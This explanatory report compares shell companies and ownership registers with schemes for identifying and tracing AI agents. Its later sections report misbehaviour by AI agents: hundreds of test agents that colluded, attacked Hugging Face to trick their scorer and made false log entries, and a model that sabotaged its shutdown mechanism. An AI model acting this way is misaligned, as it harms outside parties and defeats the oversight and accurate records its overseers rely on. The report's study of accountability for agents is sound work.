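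Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala, writing in ProMarket (2018), reported that the weekly value of cash purchases by companies fell by 66% after the first orders took effect, in a sample of 17 states and Washington, DC. That is about $45 billion a year, or 7% of all the money spent on houses in the sample. Purchases fell just as sharply in places with no order, which they attributed to fear of more regulation.

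*The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022) used the same source, the property website Zillow, over a longer period and found almost no effect. It compared counties that had an order with similar counties that did not have one yet. Its best estimate is that the orders reduced the number of cash purchases by companies by about 4%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 12%.

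Part of the difference comes from the method. Hundtofte and Rantala compared purchases before and after the orders. Collin and his co-authors also subtracted the change in counties without an order. Their method therefore could not detect a scare that hit the whole country equally, and cannot on its own refute the earlier finding.

More importantly, the two teams identified corporate buyers differently. Hundtofte and Rantala relied on a buyer-type code in Zillow's data, which was missing for many places. The later team had buyers' names for every sale and searched them for words such as "LLC". They concluded that the earlier study had probably misidentified corporate buyers, and found that the collapse disappeared once they corrected this. If Zillow's suppliers had started recording the code less often in 2016, corporate purchases would have seemed to drop everywhere at once, including in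 counties without an order. Hundtofte and Rantala found this pattern, so the later study is more convincing.

Sale prices also give no sign that companies tried to stay out of FinCEN's files. A company could have done so by buying a home just under the threshold, or by declaring a price below it and paying the rest off the books. New York's 1% "mansion tax" on homes costing $1 million or more produces an obvious cluster of sales just below that price, but Collin and colleagues found no such cluster below the FinCEN thresholds. Buyers adjusted prices to avoid a $10,000 tax, but they apparently did not mind telling the Treasury who they were. They also did not switch to trusts, which the orders did not cover.

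One possible explanation is that criminals make up too small a share of buyers to affect the totals. Collin and his co-authors think weak enforcement is more likely, because suspicious money kept flowing into the covered counties. Nobody appeared to check the names insurers submitted, and the authorities had not publicly linked any seizure or criminal investigation to the reports. FinCEN said that 37% of the reported purchases involved somebody whom a bank had also reported as suspicious. But banks often file such reports on any large cash transfer by a company, so the overlap may mean little.

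### Two British cases where behaviour changed

In June 2017, Britain made Scottish limited partnerships, which had become notorious in money-laundering scandals, report their owners. According to Global Witness, new registrations were 80% below their peak by the last quarter of that year. Brookings, an American think tank, describes a fall of more than 70% "overnight".

The 80% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the rule, since formations peaked at the end of 2015, a year and a half before the rule, and bad publicity may have put some customers off. The drop also shows only that people formed fewer entities of one kind, and they could have moved to another kind or another country. Of the partnerships already on the register, 35% said they had not finished identifying their owners.

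The evidence on property is stronger. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Britain required overseas companies that own British land to name their owners on a public register. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025), in *The End of Londongrad?*, found that new purchases by companies from tax havens then fell relative to purchases by companies from other foreign countries. This comparison controls for anything that affected all foreign buyers alike, such as interest rates or the exchange rate. The fall persisted when the researchers left out some of the havens.

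The same three researchers found little effect in the United States and a noticeable one in Britain. The British register is public, while the American reports were confidential. Britain's Land Registry also refuses to record a purchase by an overseas company that has not registered, so a buyer who ignores the rule cannot get legal title. Either difference could explain why the results differed. The British study cannot show how much of the lost investment was criminal, because some lawful owners also dislike having their names published, and sanctions on Russians were imposed at the same time.

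### Laws on paper and laws in practice

The FATF rates each country's laws and, separately, how well they work. In April 2022 it reported that 52% of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying the owners of companies, but only 9% were effective in practice. Those ratings are based on the older, looser version of Recommendation 24. The United States has been rated "Low" for effectiveness since 2016, so even a rich country with capable investigators can do badly.

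Findley and colleagues quote David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, as saying of the rules against money laundering that "everyone is doing badly". Marcus Pleyer, then the FATF's president, complained in 2021 that most banks and supervisors made sure people filled in the forms correctly but did not focus on the real risks.

### What the better registers do

A register has to verify that the named person exists and that this person owns the company. The second check failed at some banks in an experiment by Findley and colleagues. Research assistants wrote emails on behalf of companies, and these banks asked for the assistant's passport but not the owner's. The researchers counted that as a failure because a criminal could also use an assistant.

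Penalties work best when they come from an authority that the business already has reason to fear. Mentioning possible FATF penalties made no clear difference to formation agents abroad. But when emails to American firms mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure rules, the share of firms offering a company without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found that agents in tax havens, who had more to fear from international pressure, also responded to mentions of international law. The Land Registry's approach is simpler. It doesn't have to catch anyone, because buyers need its cooperation to complete a purchase.

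Linking records makes false entries easier to find. Global Witness combined the British register with other lists and found 345 companies whose owner was a disqualified director, someone banned from running a company. It checked every company for a set of such warning signs and found 2,682 with three or more. An investigator could work through that many companies, but not through four million filings. The main obstacle was that the register gave owners no unique number. A common name and a month of birth could belong to several people, and one person could appear under several addresses. Britain's new personal codes should help if investigators can search by them.

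Ownership registers can reduce abuse only if someone checks them. After Britain stopped charging for company records in 2015, searches rose from about 6 million a year to more than 2 billion. British authorities and those of the country's offshore territories, by contrast, used their confidential exchange of ownership information just over 70 times between 2016 and 2018. Most of the public searches were surely routine, and one police request may be more useful than a great many of them. But open data also lets outsiders look for patterns across the whole register. Global Witness sorted companies by address and noticed a business centre in Leeds where 95% of the 1,157 companies reported having no owner. A man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion was the director of 761 of them. Someone who looked up just one of those companies would have seen only a small, dormant business whose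 form looked lawful.

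## How far is a copied AI agent like a shell company?

The man in Leeds could be a director of 761 companies because a new company cost so little. At the £12 fee charged at the time, registering all of them would have cost about £9,100. If the authorities had closed one for fraud, its owner could have replaced it for another £12. Someone who misuses AI agents can replace them for even less. Economists and computer scientists studied cheap identities well before AI agents became a concern, and their results apply to both companies and agents.

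### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

On many online services, a user can shed a bad reputation by signing up again under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to work out how much this harms everyone else. In its model, players from a large group meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Players can see a name's full history, but not who is using it. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and newcomers take their place.

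When names are permanent, a simple rule keeps almost everybody honest. Each player cheats anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperates with everyone else. The rule fails if players can get new names for free, because a player can cheat, collect 2 points and come back as a newcomer whom everybody trusts.

The players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly. Suppose established players cheat newcomers in a fraction *q* of their meetings, and newcomers put up with it. A player still gains 1 point by cheating a cooperative partner. But a player who then takes a new name has a 1 − α chance of still being in the game next round, and in that case expects to earn (2 − α)*q* points less than one who kept a good name. Cheating therefore brings no net gain once (1 − α)(2 − α)*q* reaches 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers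 about 58% of the time, and the average player earns about 5% less than under full cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes. Honest newcomers have to accept bad treatment because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. The method also depends on players expecting to stay. If 40% left each round, *q* would have to exceed 100%, so one round of bad treatment could not deter anyone.

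Friedman and Resnick found such dues in real markets. On eBay, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but post goods to an established buyer at once. People who traded Magic cards expected the partner without a reputation to send their cards first. The trade in shelf companies makes sense for the same reason. A five-year-old company costs more than a new one but attracts less suspicion.

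Requiring real names is one remedy, but Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, argue that accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. Friedman and Resnick's proposal keeps people anonymous. A trusted intermediary would give each person a single permanent identifier for each community, without learning which identifier belongs to whom. They compare the cryptography to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a chosen identifier on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which certifies the identifier without the intermediary ever seeing it.

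A community could use such identifiers to exclude a cheat permanently, but they would help Maria's unpaid supplier less, because the supplier needs a person to sue.

### One person posing as a crowd

Identities that are easy to create also let one person pretend to be many. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 Microsoft Research paper by Douceur, named this problem. Douceur was writing about networks that store a file on several strangers' computers so that no single stranger can lose or corrupt it. If one attacker secretly runs all of those computers, that attacker can lose or corrupt every copy.

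A network without a central authority could test newcomers, for example by setting each a puzzle that takes a typical computer a minute to solve. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest member could still pass as 1,000 members. Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker with a single computer can solve one puzzle after another and collect a new identity each time, without limit.

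Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one attacker from acquiring many identities. If any ten members can admit someone, an attacker who controls ten identities can admit as many more as they like. An attacker with only one weak computer can also exploit poor coordination among honest members. If 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, the attacker can pass the tests of ten members at a time, using a different name for each group, and end up with 100 identities.

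Douceur concludes that a large network cannot keep identities distinct without some central authority, although its designers may not notice that they are relying on one. For example, a website that texts a code to each new user relies on phone companies to tell users apart.

A company registry is a central authority, but it guarantees only that the companies are distinct. Suppose a town wants three independent bids to mend a road. One owner could submit all three through separate companies or through AI agents using different names. A reliable record of who controls each bidder would reveal the common owner in either case.

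### The most that a sanction can cost

Suppose an authority can fine, ban or close an identity but cannot reach the person behind it. Let *S* be the person's loss from accepting the sanction. Let *V* be the value stored in the identity, such as money, unused credit or a good reputation, and let *P* be the burden of replacing the identity, including any expense, delay and bad treatment as a newcomer. The person can accept the sanction and lose *S*, or abandon the identity and lose *V* + *P*. They will choose the smaller loss, so they never lose more than *V* + *P*, however large the fine. The judgment-proof owner in Shavell's model faces a similar cap, set by the assets in the company.

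Money already spent on the old identity does not count toward the cost of replacing it. Companies House charges £100 to register a British company and £50 for each annual confirmation statement, so a shell that has filed its first statement has cost its owner £150. If the authorities close it while it is empty, the owner needs only another £100 to start again.

The main cost of an agent account may be a phone number. A University of Cambridge team tracked the price of getting fake accounts past text-message verification on online platforms in the year to July 2025. It averaged $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. The team attributes high prices such as Japan's to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Identity rules can therefore make replacement accounts much more expensive, though $4.93 is still very little.

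The table applies the limit to hypothetical cases, using Delaware's $110 fee and the American text-message price. The last column assumes that the authorities catch one fraud in ten, after the money is gone.

| Identity | Value stored in it | Price of another | Most its user can lose | Average loss per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Delaware LLC | $0 | $110 | $110 | $11 |
| Delaware LLC with $5,000 in the bank | $5,000 | $110 | $5,110 | $511 |
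| New agent account with $5 of credit | $5 | $0.26 | $5.26 | $0.53 |
| Agent account with a reputation worth $2,000 | $2,000 | $0.26 | $2,000.26 | $200 |
| One instance with no memory worth keeping | $0 | $0.0001 | $0.0001 | Practically nothing |

A $50 fraud is worth committing through the empty company or the new account, but not through the company with money in it or the account with a reputation. These prices are somewhat too low, because a shell usually needs a bank account to be of much use, and an AI provider may ask for a payment card as well as a phone number.

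To deter the $50 fraud, an authority would have to raise the user's maximum possible loss to at least $500. It could charge a high entry fee, but Friedman and Resnick show that no single fee suits everyone. If a rich user minds losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor user does, a fee that deters the rich user will keep the poor user out. A refundable deposit of about $495 on the new account would be fairer to honest users, who would get it back. But somebody would have to decide who had misbehaved, and a poor user might still be unable to afford the deposit.

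Under ownership rules, abandoning an identity doesn't help if the authority can trace it to a person and then find that person's other identities. The 50 Percent Rule applies to a blocked person's new company in this way, provided somebody has traced the owner. The weak point is the nominee, since Friedman and Resnick noticed that a person could still collect several permanent identifiers by borrowing other people's real names. A replacement identity then costs whatever a stranger charges to lend a name, which is probably much more than 26 cents but may be far less than the fraud brings in.

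### A company holds things and an agent does things

Shell companies and agent accounts differ in what they do for the person behind them, as well as in price. The man in Leeds could direct 761 companies because a dormant company takes up hardly any of its director's time, but he could not have run 761 trading businesses. At the price in Anthropic's example, 761 agents could all work at once for about $440 an hour. The number of people an owner can hire and trust limits what they can do through shells, while money and computing power limit what they can do through agents.

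Agents, on the other hand, do not protect their principal from creditors. The owner of the 20 vans kept $900,000 out of the victims' reach by dividing the fleet among ten companies. If the owner had kept one company and used ten agents to dispatch the vans, the victims could still have claimed against the full $1 million, because the law does not treat the agents as separate debtors. Copying agents can make it harder to prove whose agent gave the order, but once the victims identify the principal and a court finds it liable, ten agents give it no more protection than one. An owner who also wants protection from creditors can have the agents act for a shell company.

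Instances also last much less time than companies. British companies have 14 days to report a change of owner, but an instance may start, do its damage and disappear within a minute. A register of instances would mostly list instances that no longer existed. A useful record would have to be tied to something longer-lasting, such as the account that started the instance or the person who pays for it.

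Ownership rules are meant to reveal common control, but agents without a common controller can still share faults. Suppose three honest builders with different owners bid for the town's road, and each uses an agent built on the same model. An ownership register would correctly show three unconnected bidders. But if the model tends to underestimate the price of asphalt, all three bids may be too low.

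### Who fixed the internet connection?

Arbel and colleagues use a story set in 2030 to illustrate how hard it is to trace agents. A Claude app offers to speed up a user's slow internet connection, and the user taps "Yes" and goes to the kitchen. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, and works with a group of small open-weight Qwen agents and with Alexa, which runs the household's devices. Twenty minutes later, Alexa offers the technical details, and the user declines.

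Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using nearby access points without permission, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. The records show that an agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody claims that agent. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and MeshBoost, a mapping service that the agents consulted, says its own AIs only relay data from users.

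Thin identity would tell the FBI which person or organisation sent the unclaimed agent. In one version of the story, a criminal used GPT-7 to set a trap for other people's agents. In another, nobody meant harm, but somebody was careless. A court cannot decide whether someone was careless until it knows whose agent acted. Arbel and colleagues add that even honest users have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because anyone who runs an agent risks being held liable.

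Thick identity would answer the separate question of how many AI actors there were. The Claude agent and its seventeen copies might be one actor or eighteen, and the Qwen agents might have been only their tools. Arbel and colleagues think the law will sometimes have to penalize AI agents themselves, and a penalty works only if it affects the agent that misbehaved.

They explain this with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin values the other's success as much as her own, Anna may confess to what Betty did, or give Betty her savings before a court can take them. The law should treat the twins as two actors in the first case and as one in the second. It would likewise have to draw the boundaries between AI agents according to their goals, and these boundaries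 may not match those between models, accounts or instances.

### Six obstacles to counting

Arbel and colleagues list six reasons why this is hard. Companies raise versions of most of them, as the table shows.

| Obstacle | Why it makes agents hard to count | Nearest equivalent among companies |
|---|---|---|
| Swarms | One agent may start many copies to share a task | A group of companies under one owner |
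| Coordination across models | Agents from rival makers may work closely together | A joint venture |
| Gradual replacement | An agent's weights, instructions and memory may all change over time | A company that changes its name, owners and business |
| Rapid creation and destruction | An instance may exist only for one small task | A company that its owner closes after a single deal |
| Copying | Two copies may inherit different parts of the original | A company that splits and divides its debts |
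| Limits on observation | Nobody can read an agent's goals directly from its weights | A secret agreement with a nominee |

Company law settles most of these problems by decree. A company keeps its registration number even if every shareholder, director and employee leaves, so nobody has to decide whether it is still the same company. When Johnson & Johnson moved its talc claims into Red River, legal documents fixed which company owed what. A government could number agents too, and that might be enough for thin identity, since any workable unit will do if it can be traced to a responsible human.

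For thick identity, a number would help only if the systems that shared it also shared goals, and researchers know little about which systems do. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions said they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern to their copies. That is possible, but the wording had a fairly small effect, and a more dramatic instruction might change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

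### Seven hundred agents and one company

Counting agents became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a research group.

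About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that could not be completed as set. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events spread across many short-lived computing environments. The company did not know which model had carried out the attack, or whether it was a commercial service or an open-weight model.

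OpenAI did not know at first who was behind the attack either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. The attack had peaked between 11 and 13 July, so tracing it took about a week, even though the agents had been running on OpenAI's systems.

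Hugging Face would have known whom to call if the agents' traffic had carried a reliable label. But the label would work only if the agents could not alter it. Wijk and colleagues found false entries made by the agents in at least 7% of the transcripts they examined, although all the entries they noticed were small tests.

Once OpenAI had come forward, the number of agents mattered much less. California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the state's unfair competition law. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only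 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California can bring this case without deciding whether 700 agents are one actor or 700, because a single large company with a known address started all the agents, kept their records and admitted responsibility. If a stranger had run an open-weight model on rented computers, Hugging Face would have had to trace the rental account first, and might have found a shell company behind it.

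Counting the agents took far more work than naming their owner. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that people had believed one or two agents carried out the attack. To get a better count, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The agents had chosen their own names, and two working on the same task picked almost identical ones.

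Even with a precise count of instances, we could not say how many actors there were in Arbel and colleagues' sense. During the main phase of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the others and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the group. Failing one of those agents as a punishment would have done little to deter it, just as punishing Anna does little to deter a twin who shares her goals.

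But the agents also duplicated one another's work, and their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict, so "one actor" does not describe them well either. The 90% figure also does not prove that copies of a model naturally act together, because the agents had read the same messages and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations.

There is better evidence here that copies can share faults. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no case of it misleading them, but could not rule it out. An auditor who used ten copies of the same model to check one another would face Douceur's problem, because ten opinions from one source may be worth little more than one.

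### When the owner did not want it

OpenAI described the attack as the kind of dangerous action that "no human directed". A beneficial ownership register is designed for cases that a human did direct. Investigators look for a shell company's owner because the owner usually decided what the shell did and kept the proceeds. OpenAI was the principal of all 700 agents, but knowing that alone would not have explained why they attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not benefit from the attack.

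Companies have disloyal employees too, and the law can punish both the company and the employee. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Wal-Mart worker who goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart should be liable if it encouraged him or ignored obvious warnings. Often it could not have known, so it matters that the law can also threaten the worker, who knows his own plans and can choose not to carry them out. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents likewise pursue goals their principals cannot fully predict, and that monitoring every step would cost more than the agent is worth. Holding only humans liable would therefore leave some harm undeterred.

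Jack Balkin, a law professor, argued in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots cause harm. Arbel and colleagues quote him and reply that a penalty can influence an agent, conscious or not, as long as the agent adjusts its plans when some of its options become less attractive. Agents do adjust their plans to obstacles. But an instance with no property and no future has almost nothing to lose, so the limit on sanctions applies to the agent as well as to its principal. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company through which agents would hold property that a court can take.

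Until agents have something to lose, the law has to work through people who do, and its effect depends on which people it holds liable. OpenAI ran the test on computers it controlled and could switch the agents off. Liability gives a principal with that kind of control good reason to take more care, and after the attack OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely. The user in the network story was also a principal, but only tapped "Yes" and went to the kitchen. A register modelled on beneficial ownership would name that user and might leave out the companies that built the agents and could have stopped them from connecting to a defence contractor's network.

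## What would an ownership register for AI agents record?

Many AI agents are closer to a discretionary trust than to a company with a single owner, because several people have partial control and no one is clearly the owner. A register that named only the user who gave approval would miss the others. The Financial Action Task Force wants everyone with a role in a trust on record, and an agent register could follow that example. Its drafters would first have to decide what counts as one agent.

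### What gets an entry

Suppose Tern Travel, a small agency, builds a booking agent on a commercial model, and 5,000 customers use it in one day. A register could list the model, each customer's instance, Tern as the principal, or the deployment, meaning Tern's combination of model, instructions, tools and account.

| Unit | Tern's entries for the day | How long an entry stays accurate | What it identifies |
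|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1, shared with every other business that uses the model | Months | The developer's product |
| Deployment | 1 | Until Tern changes the model, instructions or tools | Tern's booking agent |
| Instance | 5,000 | Minutes | One customer's session |
| Principal | 1 | Years | Tern |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance, which in its scheme is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same system can behave differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one of them. A complaint about Tern's agent is easier to investigate if it leads to the session that went wrong. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history.

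Chan and colleagues propose an ID made up of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string, with one half for the system and the other for the instance. The attributes are whatever information the provider attaches. Chan and colleagues suggest a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for example when an agent works with critical infrastructure. In other cases, an investigator would take the ID to the company that runs the system and ask whose account it was.

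An ID of this kind is more like a number plate than an ownership record. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and others, distinguishes "identity binding", which authenticates a person or organisation and links it to an agent or its actions, from "certification", which gives assurance about how the agent behaves. Verifying who owns an agent doesn't show that the agent is safe, and a swindler can own a well-tested agent.

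An register for tracing ownership is better organized by principal than by instance, because entries about principals last. Someone who has been harmed starts from one action at one moment, so the label that leads them to the entry is better attached to the instance. Linking that label reliably to the entry is the difficult part.

### Who counts as the principal?

Four parties have some control over Tern's agent.

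| Party | What it controls | What it could do after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training | Retrain or withdraw the model |
| Host | The computers | Stop the instance and hand over its logs |
| Tern | Instructions, tools and spending limits | Switch off the agent and pay compensation |
| Customer | The request | Explain what they asked for |

The register might have to list all four if it covered everyone with substantial control, as the American rules did for companies. If it covered only owners, there might be nobody to list, because an instance has no shares.

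Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report a design that would record several of these roles. It came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI labs, regulators, standards bodies and industry. Each agent would have a "profile" in a registry run by a third party. The profile would include an "agent bill of materials" listing the models behind the agent, their test results and the company that provides the agent. Other fields would name the principal and state what the agent may do and who approved it.

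The design defines the principal as the ultimate "legal person" on whose behalf the agent acts, which allows the chain to end with a company, whereas the FATF requires it to end with a human. If Tern is a Delaware LLC, an injured customer could read an accurate profile of its agent and still not learn who is behind Tern. An agent register that accepts companies as principals therefore depends on a separate register of who owns those companies, and the United States has just exempted nearly every company from its ownership register.

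Outsiders also need to see that an agent is involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that agents now often impersonate their users. If Tern's agent works through the customer's own browser, the airline's records show only the customer. The paper recommends that the access token, the digital pass that software shows to a service, name both the user who delegated the task and the agent that carries it out. The token for Tern's agent would also need to name Tern, because Tern stands between the customer and the provider. Chan and colleagues noticed such chains, in which one company runs a system that another adapts for its own users, but left them for later work.

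*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that third parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that it has permission for what it is doing. Beneficial ownership rules don't record what owners permit their companies to do. Permissions are also hard to write down. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000. A credential can easily state the $100,000 budget, but not every way of making the money that the user would have refused.

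### What do copies inherit?

Chan and colleagues suggest how a provider could assign identifiers as users restart, split and combine instances.

| What the user does | Identifier |
|---|---|
| Opens a new chat | New |
| Reloads a saved session | The old one, because its past incidents may still matter |
| Regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | One for each version, with links to the original |
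| Combines several instances into one system | New, with links to the parts |
| Fine-tunes the system (trains it further on their own data) | New system identifier, with a link to the original system's |

The links are most useful against someone who hides behind subagents. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent creates subagents, perhaps with several providers, and each subagent calls victims through a telephone service. The service stores each subagent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the providers, get a warrant for the logs if they need one, and follow the links from the subagents to the original agent and its user.

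Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably have traced the callers' internet addresses instead, so in this case the IDs mainly save time. Users can also break the links easily by pasting the text of an old session into a new one, because the provider will see two unrelated instances. A shell company's owner does much the same by closing one company and opening another with no recorded connection. Providers could search for sessions with suspiciously similar contents, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and think it may be appropriate only in high-stakes domains.

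### Credentials that agents pass down

Hadfield and colleagues want a system that works whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Nobody can file and correct a register entry in 20 milliseconds. A chain of signed credentials avoids this problem, because nobody has to report the short-lived copies to the registry.

The chain relies on digital signatures. Each party has a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check those signatures. A typical chain would work like this:

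1. The registry checks a firm's identity and signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to the firm.
2. The firm signs a credential for one of its agents, stating the agent's public key, what it may do and when the credential expires.
3. The agent signs a narrower credential for each subagent it starts.
4. The subagent shows the whole chain to a supplier and signs its request with its own key.
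5. The supplier checks every signature and expiry date, and checks that nobody in the chain has granted more than they were given.

A subagent that runs for five minutes can have a credential that expires after ten, so nobody has to report when the subagent stops. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for companies run by AIs, in which an AI manager would pass limited permissions to subordinate AIs.

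Payment companies already use parts of this. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's approval as a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, and a Visa protocol authenticates agents to merchants.

But a chain checks one request at a time, so it can miss when agents together exceed the firm's overall limit. Suppose a firm wants to spend at most $1 million a day and gives each of 1,000 agents a daily limit of $5,000. The agents could spend $5 million in a day without any of them exceeding its own limit. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the amount of each purchase against both the agent's limit and the firm's before issuing a single-use credential. The drawback is that every agent has to consult a central record before each purchase.

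### What proves an entry true?

Britain's company register once accepted a false entry naming Jesus Christ as an owner, so an agent register needs a way to reject such entries. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks on an ID system. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in a provider's name, or attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, and the provider's digital signature guards against forgery. The provider can prevent the third attack by cryptographically binding the ID to each of the agent's outputs.

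These defences establish where an ID came from, but not that the provider told the truth or kept the information current. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) goes further with a prototype that uses a biometric check to establish who operates the agent and a cryptographic proof to establish which program ran. The proof prevents anyone from swapping in different code under the same identity. But the biometric check can't reveal that someone else is paying the operator, and an agent whose program is unchanged can still misbehave after reading hidden instructions on a web page.

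A register for AI agents can easily copy the form of a company register without its checks. Agent Registry's *The Handelsregister Analogy* describes a small voluntary project that imitates Germany's commercial register field by field. The managing director becomes a "liability person", a subsidiary becomes a child agent that carries its parent's number, and a regulator can suspend an entry. But the German register relies on a notary to check the director's identity, while the agent register records blockchain addresses, which anybody can create without showing a document. Registration is free for the agent and costs the project about half a cent. A fraudster could register a thousand agents under invented liability persons, and the entries would look the same as genuine ones.

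### China's identity system and NIST's standards

China has built a system with stronger identity checks. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a national identity layer that was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. They helped build and run it, so their account is first-hand but not independent.

The system splits the record linking an agent to its principal across two government bodies. A person first proves their identity, including by a facial check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center (SIC) a reference number for that person, but not their name. The person then links an agent, and SIC records the agent's public key beside the reference number and issues a credential. A business that deals with the agent can then verify that it is linked to an identified person without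 learning who that person is. To trace the agent, a legal authority must get the number from SIC and then the name from the ministry.

People prove their identity once and can then link as many agents as they like. He and colleagues acknowledge that this helps "straw principals", who, like company nominees, verify themselves and then lend out their names. If a straw principal charges $200 and the real user links 1,000 agents, hiding the user's identity costs 20 cents per agent. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, because other real-name systems have produced one. When the principal is a company, the system checks business registration records instead, so the problem with Tern's LLC could arise in China too.

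Subagents that share their parent's software connection also share its key. Their signatures therefore look the same as the parent's, so a trace can identify the group but not the subagent that acted.

As of July 2026, Chinese law did not require anyone to link an agent to a principal through this system. In June 2026 the government also published seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and use tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). One of the seven covers identity codes for the agents themselves (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). The standards are guidance rather than binding rules (每日新闻摘录, 2026, *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*).

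On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry gave the codes more weight in a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in agents. 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) summarises the notice in Chinese. Such devices must pass tests of how they work with their agents before they can connect to the network, but the notice says only that agents used on them "should" carry a unique code, with reference to the national standards. This falls short of an ownership register because a unique code can distinguish one agent from another without naming anybody responsible for it.

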